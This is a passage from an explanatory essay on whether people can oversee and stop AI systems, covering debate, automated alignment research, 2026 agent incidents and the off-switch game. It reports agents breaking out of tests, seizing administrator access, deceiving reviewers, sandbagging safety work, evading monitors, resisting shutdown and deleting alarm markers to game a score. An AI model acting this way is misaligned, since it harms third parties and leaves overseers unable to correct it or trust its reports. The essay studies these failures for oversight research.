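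This shifted most of the effort from writing to checking. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation took about two days and making it work took the other nine. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the whole job by hand.

He lists 19 known faults that the new version introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old ones that it removed. One fault came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Zig the line runs in every version of the program, but in Rust it is left out of the version that users get, so the developers' own copies worked. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed this too, so reading everything wouldn't necessarily have been safer than testing.

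Claude Code has run on the translated version of Bun since June. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the released program. People outside Anthropic can therefore verify that the code is in use, but this doesn't show how many faults remain.

Bun was close to an ideal case, because the old program supplied the right answers. A team writing something new has to decide what the right answers are. If the same agent writes the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both. Tests also cover only what someone thought to test. Bun's developers have since run 11 rounds of automated security review and fed the program billions of random inputs to look for more faults.

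### Helping a weaker judge

Tests worked for Bun because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. People may therefore be able to supervise a system that is better or faster than they are, if somebody can turn its work into something easy to check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

One approach is AI-assisted critique, in which a model looks for faults in a piece of work and a person decides whether each one is real. Bun's reviewing agents looked for faults in the same way, for the agent that applied their corrections. Critique makes bad work easier to reject, but it is less helpful for showing that work is good, because a critic that reports no faults may have missed some.

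In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose the manager wants to know whether a 40-page contract lets her pay a supplier after 60 days. One model argues that it does. The other cites clause 14, which sets a 30-day limit, so she has to read only that clause instead of all 40 pages. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer might not have mentioned the clause.

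Experiments have found something similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges did worse with a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than with a debate. When both the judges and the adviser were human, many of the judges' errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

It is less clear how weak the judge can be. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved people's judgement, but its effects on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about using a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger model. But it cites an earlier study of four kinds of oversight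 game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

If these results hold up, they are a problem for oversight at machine speed, because debate seems to work most reliably with human judges, who are slow. Replacing them with weaker models saves time but may lose the benefit of debate.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* borrows a more exact idea from computer science. In a textbook example, a man who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks which he did. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess. A friend who is bluffing will answer ten questions correctly only once in

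2^10 = 1,024

attempts. After ten right answers, the man has good reason to believe a claim that he can't see for himself.

The method fails if the friend can influence when the checker swaps the balls. The same problem arises with a language model, whose answers affect what the checker asks next. The paper therefore requires the chance of catching a false claim to hold however the conversation has gone. People can arrange that for coloured balls, but it is much harder for a question such as whether a new AI system is safe.

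### When the work is safety research

If people can't check AI at machine speed, they might ask AI to make AI safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to train a small model to behave better, and tested them for up to 48 hours. The copies could see one another's results.

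Nobody could have followed 1,601 proposed methods closely, so the researchers built the checks into the process. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper once it knew the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules. A separate program did the scoring, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing one set of test questions.

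The best methods improved behaviour on the hidden tests in all ten cases, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who worked on seven of the ten problems. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so companies have a reason to use agents to search for methods.

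In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The result suggests that a weaker system can correct a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker, scoring 156 to Opus 4.8's 158 on a general index of capability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people could correct a system far more capable than they are.

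Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating by the agents among the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by luck, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor that found them was also Opus 4.8, and it may have missed others. If it caught half of the cheating, the true number would be about 78. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

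### Who checks the checker?

People had already designed tests for all ten problems in that study. Work without such tests is harder to hand over. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research depends on many judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory result reveals about a model's behaviour in the world. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

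Under one plan, each generation of AI would help people decide whether the next is safe. Agent 1 would provide the evidence about agent 2, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on. This plan could fail even if no agent is plotting against people. If agent 1 makes a mistake that nobody notices, people may release an unsafe agent 2 and then rely on it to assess agent 3. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here the later experiment may be the release itself.

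Adding more evidence may not help much either. Suppose people start with even odds that a new model is safe, and ten studies each make safety twice as likely relative to danger. If the studies are independent, the odds become

2^10 to 1,

and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten rest on the same assumption and add nothing to one another, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is 33 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect such overlaps to be common when one model writes all the studies, because its copies share the same training and the same blind spots. They also think that present forms of debate don't solve this problem. A debate can show whether a particular study is sound, but someone still has to judge how much ten overlapping studies prove together.

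Having a different company's model check the work might reduce the overlap, although models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes. The Claude Code experiment suggests that even people and machines fail on some of the same commands. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's errors to be harder for people to spot than a coworker's, partly because some won't resemble human errors, and partly because people train models to produce work that looks right to them, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.

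But people can test a checker with planted errors, just as they can test a human reviewer, so they don't need an endless series of checkers. Anthropic gave its checker 1,053 known dangerous commands, and the checker missed 116. Anthropic could count the misses without trusting the checker or following its reasoning. The same method could measure how much cheating a monitor misses.

This works only for mistakes that people know how to plant. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past Anthropic's checker, the checker missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic had strengthened it. The rate may be different for other attacks. A checker that recognises a test might also do better on it than in ordinary use.

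Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for debate and other aids to judgement. Researchers would give non-experts questions that only experts can answer, let AI help them, and compare their answers with the experts'. If the non-experts did well, that would be good evidence that people can supervise work somewhat beyond their own ability. It wouldn't show whether they can supervise work on questions that no expert can answer, because nobody could mark those answers.

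## Can people notice and stop a system in time?

Even a good checker lets some harmful actions through, so somebody has to notice them and stop the system before it does more damage. Public records of four incidents are detailed enough to show how long both steps took. The oldest incident involved an ordinary trading program, not AI.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Late that July, a technician copying new software to the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders missed one, and nobody checked. When the market opened at 9.30 am on 1 August, that server ran old code that no longer counted completed trades, so it kept sending orders that had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, according to the SEC's *In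 the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled with the SEC, the US market regulator, without admitting or denying the findings.

From 8.01 am Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw enormous positions building up as soon as trading began. But their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and the account they were looking at combined positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell what was causing the problem. Technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those fail too.

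Trying to understand the fault used up the time, and a wrong guess made things worse. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. People don't always have to understand a fault before they stop the machine. Suppose that disconnecting for the morning would have cost Knight $2 million in lost business (an invented figure). Someone who put the probability of a serious fault at *p* should have disconnected at once if

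*p* × $460 million > $2 million,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 0.4 per cent. Even someone who expected 99 such alarms in 100 to be false should have disconnected first and investigated afterwards.

This reasoning works only where stopping is safe. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 couldn't stop the plane while they worked out which instruments to trust.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

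OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's live systems from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI had received the first warnings weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, around 26 May an internal team saw agents passing messages through a channel not intended for that purpose and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alarm to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

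On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal software service. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route.

The alarm in June went off two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems, so noticing was not the main problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did stop it on 5 July but restarted it two days later without having found every way the agents could get out. People at Knight should have stopped before they understood the fault, but OpenAI's experience suggests that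 people also need to understand a fault before they restart.

OpenAI noticed nothing for 11 days from 8 July. Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That was quick by the standards of these incidents, but the agents had taken less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alarm now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

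Hugging Face could lock the agents out but not switch them off. It didn't know that they belonged to OpenAI, which could switch them off but didn't know what they had done. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm on 19 July warned of unusual activity inside OpenAI. The next day, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled, and connected the agents to the attack.

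By then, agents had also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI's account supports the facts behind his description, but the company regained control by removing the agents' accounts and rebuilding the affected systems. The incident therefore doesn't meet the narrow definition of loss of control, in which recovery is extremely costly or impossible.

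Stopping everything took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI halted the test on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that every run involving the family of models was shut down. On 29 July they found another version still running. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes the same danger in a hypothetical military system. An operator withdraws an agent's authority and sees a confirmation on her screen, but a second agent continues through another service. The article recommends that defence agencies measure how long it takes to revoke authority everywhere, and warns against relying on averages. A stop that takes one minute 95 per cent of the time and an hour otherwise averages about four minutes, but it would come too late one time in 20 to prevent a harm that takes ten minutes.

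### When the clock starts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine in an unusual way. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the agents' behaviour to between 25 and 28 July, so up to three days passed before staff stopped it. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

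AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a maintainer refused. The refusal supports having a human in the loop, though AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

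The Medicare case took much longer. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

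The total delay was 88 days. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the agency took 5 more to close the portal. The agent's task was long over by then, so closing the portal could only prevent others from using the same security flaw. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

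The timing condition has no separate term for reporting a problem, on the assumption that whoever notices it can also act on it. If one organisation notices the problem and another has to act, the delay between them must be added to the total time. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts first, and that it had learned to tell people even when its information was incomplete. Knight's technicians had also put understanding the problem first.

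Part of the delay was on the Australian side. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

| Incident | Start | Noticed | Stopped | Known harm | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 1 August, 9.30 am | Almost at once | About 45 minutes later | Loss of over $460 million | Understanding and deciding |
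| Hugging Face, 2026 | 11 July | About 11 July by Hugging Face, 19 July by OpenAI | Access cut on 13 July, test halted on 20 July | Agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Deciding in June, noticing in July |
| AISI tests, 2026 | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | None found | Noticing |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | 19 June | By 12 August | Portal offline on 15 September | Agent read non-public statistics and files, with no sign that it saw patient records | Noticing, then telling |

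### Tests and ordinary use

The three AI incidents happened inside organisations that were training or testing models without some of the usual safeguards. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the filters that block cyberattacks. It had also misworded some tasks, so they appeared to have no permitted solution. OpenAI's tests included impossible tasks.

OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. This is the company's own measurement, and even a large reduction may not be enough when there are many runs. If the rate fell from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about 100 attacks.

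Disclosures in the autumn suggested that such behaviour was not just a product of artificial tests. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed restrictions to reach data they weren't allowed to see. According to Eurasia Review, the company said these cases had minimal effects but several had occurred during regular use of its agents.

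OpenAI also published a series of cases in October. In one, a model in training obtained hospital-bed figures that a government statistics website had denied it access to, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAIの学習中AI、政府統計サイトの認可を破りデータ取得 試験用の暗号資産も無断使用* (2026). On 18 November the company disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone with no right to see it. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

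By early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. In November California sued the company over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI denies that it neglects safety.

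These numbers depend partly on how hard companies look. Anthropic's earliest known incidents date from April, but it disclosed them only in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which models had reached the open internet by mistake. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 100,000 would have produced about 4,800 false alarms, or 1,200 for every real case.

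Some misbehaviour is less visible than a break-in. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring criteria when a task was presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when a matching task was presented as work on capabilities. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the problem where its researchers first noticed it. One of the researchers said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that Astra finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, people could take months to notice a fault that looks like mediocre work.

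Astra's successor may be harder to monitor. Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested and, in some tests, is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

One remedy is to stop a system automatically instead of waiting for a person to react. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for attempts to break out of a test environment. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This gives people time to work out what happened, but only when the check recognises the problem.

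### Would a system accept being stopped?

Most of the delay in these incidents came from people and organisations, but a system that resisted would add to it. When someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's worst case, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI's account doesn't mention any agent resisting the order to end the runs, however. By contrast, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort in one of Anthropic's incidents, but its attempts failed and it then read a stranger's personal information, according to Hindustan Times.

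The best-known experiments on resistance to shutdown come from Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. In 2025 it gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could keep working. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with an explicit one.

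Some people saw this as the beginning of a survival drive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked at the same kind of experiment and attributed the resistance to conflicting instructions. The models were told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

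Palisade replied with further tests, where clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it in every model. Some models also resisted more when told they would never run again, which is hard to explain by a conflict between two tasks. But a model with no drive to keep running may still resist because it learned from human writing that characters in this situation do.

A third explanation is that a model may learn to treat anything that prevents it from finishing a task as an obstacle, because developers reward models for finishing tasks. This could happen without the model being confused or wanting to survive. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack describes persistence as a valuable trait that can also make misaligned behaviour worse.

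The remedy depends on why models resist shutdown. If the cause is conflicting instructions, developers can give every stop order clear priority. If training has produced a general tendency to get past obstacles, better wording may only hide that tendency until the stakes are higher. In either case, testers need many runs, because a model that accepts shutdown in all of 100 tests could still resist up to 3 per cent of the time. These experiments used models from 2025, so they provide little evidence of how often current ones resist.

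### The off-switch game

A machine might also let people switch it off because it has a good reason to. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when it would. The machine in their model is designed to pursue the human's goals but is uncertain what they are. It can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

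Suppose the manager's email agent is considering a long contract with a supplier. Let *u* be the contract's value to her. The agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that *u* is +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10. If it signs, it can expect

*E*[*u*] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to the manager, who knows whether the contract is good and decides rationally, she will allow a good contract and stop a bad one, so it can expect

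*E*[max(*u*, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is therefore worth 4 more than signing. The agent defers because her decision gives it information that it lacks, not out of obedience. An agent that disabled its switch would lose that information. With a rational human, deferring is never worse than the other two options, because max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0.

The result weakens if she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *ε*, whether the contract is good or bad, deferring is worth

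0.6 × 10 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.4 × 10 × *ε* = 6 − 10*ε*.

With an error rate of 40 per cent, deferring is worth 2, the same as signing. Real reviewers can do worse. The testers in Anthropic's study approved about 86 per cent of dangerous commands. If the manager missed bad contracts that often and also stopped 10 per cent of good ones, deferring would be worth 5.4 − 3.44 = 1.96. That is just below the 2 from signing, so even an agent acting in her interests would do slightly better to sign without deferring to her.

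It also weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If the agent thinks the contract is good with probability *p*, signing is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring 10(*p* − *ε*), so it should defer rather than sign only if

*ε* < 1 − *p*.

The manager's error rate has to be lower than the agent's own chance of being wrong. If the agent is 60 per cent confident, she has to be right more than 60 times in 100, and if it is 99 per cent confident, more than 99 times. If consulting her also causes delay, her judgement has to be better still.

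This is a problem if the machine is overconfident, though one that really knows what people want has little need to ask. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure when it should be only 60 per cent sure, and the manager errs 5 per cent of the time. The agent calculates that signing is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it signs, when in fact signing is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. Ryan Carey made a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that the incentive to accept shutdown can disappear if programmers give the machine mistaken beliefs about people's preferences.

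Russell proposes designing machines that stay uncertain about what people want, so that they always have something to learn from being switched off. This helps only if the machines are uncertain about the things their designers got wrong. For example, an agent may be unsure which supplier a manager prefers but wrongly certain that she cares only about price.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues, including Russell, showed that a machine can also have a reason to avoid the switch when the human is perfectly rational, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. For example, the agent may have read a message that explains why a strange-looking contract is a good one. It may then expect the manager to stop it because she hasn't seen the message. Letting the agent show her the message would help, but she would have to trust that the message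 is genuine.

The game's most important assumption is that the machine's objective is the human's good. An agent whose only objective is a high test score has no reason to give weight to her decision, and it loses points if she switches it off.

Other researchers want agents to accept shutdown without depending on this kind of calculation. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed learning methods that keep an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer running times, so that they would give up nothing to delay a shutdown. It is unclear whether such training would still work in agents as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

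Nate Soares and colleagues pointed out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent made indifferent to being switched off may also not mind if the switch breaks. It would then have no reason to repair the switch, or to build a working one into any new system it creates.

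## Does self-programming take people out of the process?

Human control depends partly on how much of the work of changing AI systems people still do or check, because a new system without a working off switch would come into use only if nobody noticed that the switch was missing or broken. Some researchers have built agents that rewrite their own code, and AI companies now use agents for much of the work on their next models.

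### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of ordinary Python code around a language model and can run commands and edit files. The system then repeats five steps:

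1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own past tests and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more.
5. A new agent that works and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

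Keeping the weaker agents was useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always built on the latest version made less progress.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make. For example, the first agent could only overwrite a whole file, while later ones could replace a single passage. When only the original agent made changes, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the better agents were also better at improving agents.

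People chose the language model, the tests, the rule for picking parents, the time limits and the isolated environment before this cycle began, and the model's numerical settings never changed. But nobody approved the individual changes. A version entered the archive by passing automatic tests, and people could read the record afterwards.

### Improving the improver

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Their agents compare several of their own failures, or look at how another agent handled the same task, before changing anything. With 24 rewrites, this raised the score of a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on part of Polyglot. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, or six more tasks. The final scores aren't comparable with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because this model was much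 better than the 2025 one to begin with and may have seen some of these public tasks in training.

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's capacity to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to produce this kind of improvement in *Hyperagents* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine used a human-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. A hyperagent can also rewrite that procedure. Some of the resulting agents added a memory for past lessons and a record of which changes had helped.

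The researchers then took "improvers" that had evolved on two other tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for training robots, and had them produce agents that grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. In 50 rounds these improvers raised the median accuracy from 0 to 63 per cent, while the original improver did not raise it.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first agents scored zero for not answering in the required format, not for grading badly. In a longer run of 200 rounds, improvers could also keep rewriting themselves. The original system reached 61 per cent and the one with a head start reached 64 per cent, but that difference could be chance. So agents can learn to improve agents, but *Hyperagents* doesn't claim to have shown that the process speeds itself up.

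### A perfect score for the wrong change

Once tests replace human approval, a mistake in the scoring can misdirect the whole process. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a very long input, the model sometimes made up a command and its result instead of running anything. It might report that six tests had passed when it had run none.

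To detect this, the researchers had the software put a marker in the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. A scoring program checked for these imitations and gave each agent up to 2 points.

One version scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as removing imaginary tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The scoring program then had nothing to find, but the model was still inventing results. The agents had been told not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the scoring code from them. This kind of cheating was more common when the scoring code was visible.

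The score therefore ranked the two versions in the wrong order. Because the system favours high-scoring parents, it would also have tended to build on the version that had disabled the alarm. Nobody could tell from the score that the alarm had been disabled, so somebody had to look at the change itself.

### Why approval doesn't carry over

Suppose the manager tests her email agent thoroughly and approves it, and the agent then rewrites itself 50 times. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of adding a serious fault that the tests miss, and later rewrites don't remove it, the chance that the latest version has at least one such fault is

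1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40 per cent.

Liu and colleagues warn of this kind of inheritance, in which a bad edit "can persist in later descendants".

Approving every change separately would help but wouldn't be enough. One rewrite might let the agent save all attachments so that it can find them again. A later one might let it share saved files with suppliers to speed up orders. The manager could reasonably approve each of them, but together they could lead the agent to send the payroll file to a supplier. To catch this, she would have to examine all of the new version, including the parts that hadn't changed.

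The same code can also perform differently with another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 50 per cent of the tasks with the model it had evolved with, 33 per cent with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These scores measure skill, but I see no reason why safety should carry over more reliably. A company that replaces the model therefore needs a new approval, even if the agent's code hasn't changed.

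Some agents don't have separate versions that a person could approve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. People can limit what such an agent may change, but they can't approve the agent that will finish the task, because it doesn't exist when the task begins.

### What no checker can decide

People may be unable to examine every version, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no program could do this for them in general. Their paper, published in a journal in 2021, relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish.

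For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that carries it out and then deletes a company's files. The program does harm if and only if the calculation finishes. An automated checker that was always right about harm could therefore also tell whether any given calculation finishes. Turing showed that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker can exist.

Even a short program can be hard to judge. If it searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, the checker has to settle a question mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

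The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about *every* program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence that can run any program a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. People can refuse to use such programs. They can also use a checker that accepts a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe, and rejects everything else, including many harmless programs. A time limit guarantees that a program stops, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents all ran under one.

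Programmers have built software to be verified this way. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof has about 200,000.

Turing's theorem also applies to payroll software, which companies use without a universal checker, so the theorem is weak evidence that AI in particular is uncontrollable.

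However, self-programming makes the reply harder to use. A verified agent can become unverified with its first rewrite, unless every new version must also be verified by proof. The Gödel machine had that rule. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results instead.

A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. A Gödel machine built to maximize its score in the experiment with the markers might well have proved, correctly, that deleting the markers would raise that score. The problem is worse for a language model, because nobody knows how to write "does no harm" as a specification.

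Verification is probably most useful for the software around an agent. Nobody can prove that the manager's agent is harmless, but an engineer could prove that a short payment program refuses every transfer above $500, whatever the agent asks for. This would protect the manager from large transfers, but not from other harms such as a rude email, and only as long as the agent can't rewrite the payment program.

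### How much of AI does AI build?

AI companies use agents alongside people to write code and run experiments for the next model. They don't let an agent rewrite itself for two weeks and then release the best version. Almost all the figures on how much of this work agents do come from the companies themselves.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and offered internal evidence instead. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. (A headline in The Decoder says over 90 per cent.) But the share of code doesn't measure the share of decisions, because a model can write every line of a program that a person designed.

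A newer index comes closer to measuring who is in charge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise this work.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is an obvious weakness. If Claude led 10 per cent of the work and the rater wrongly credited it with 18 per cent of the rest, the index would show 26 per cent. But the same error rate would have put February's figure far above 1 per cent. A constant bias therefore can't explain the rise, although a change in the rater or in the kind of work might.

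OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the term means a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

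OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's next goal, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), is an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

There is less evidence from outside the companies. METR's investigation at Anthropic and the useless tests that models designed for METR's staff both fit the companies' own description of agents as better at carrying out research than at planning it.

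### The slowest step

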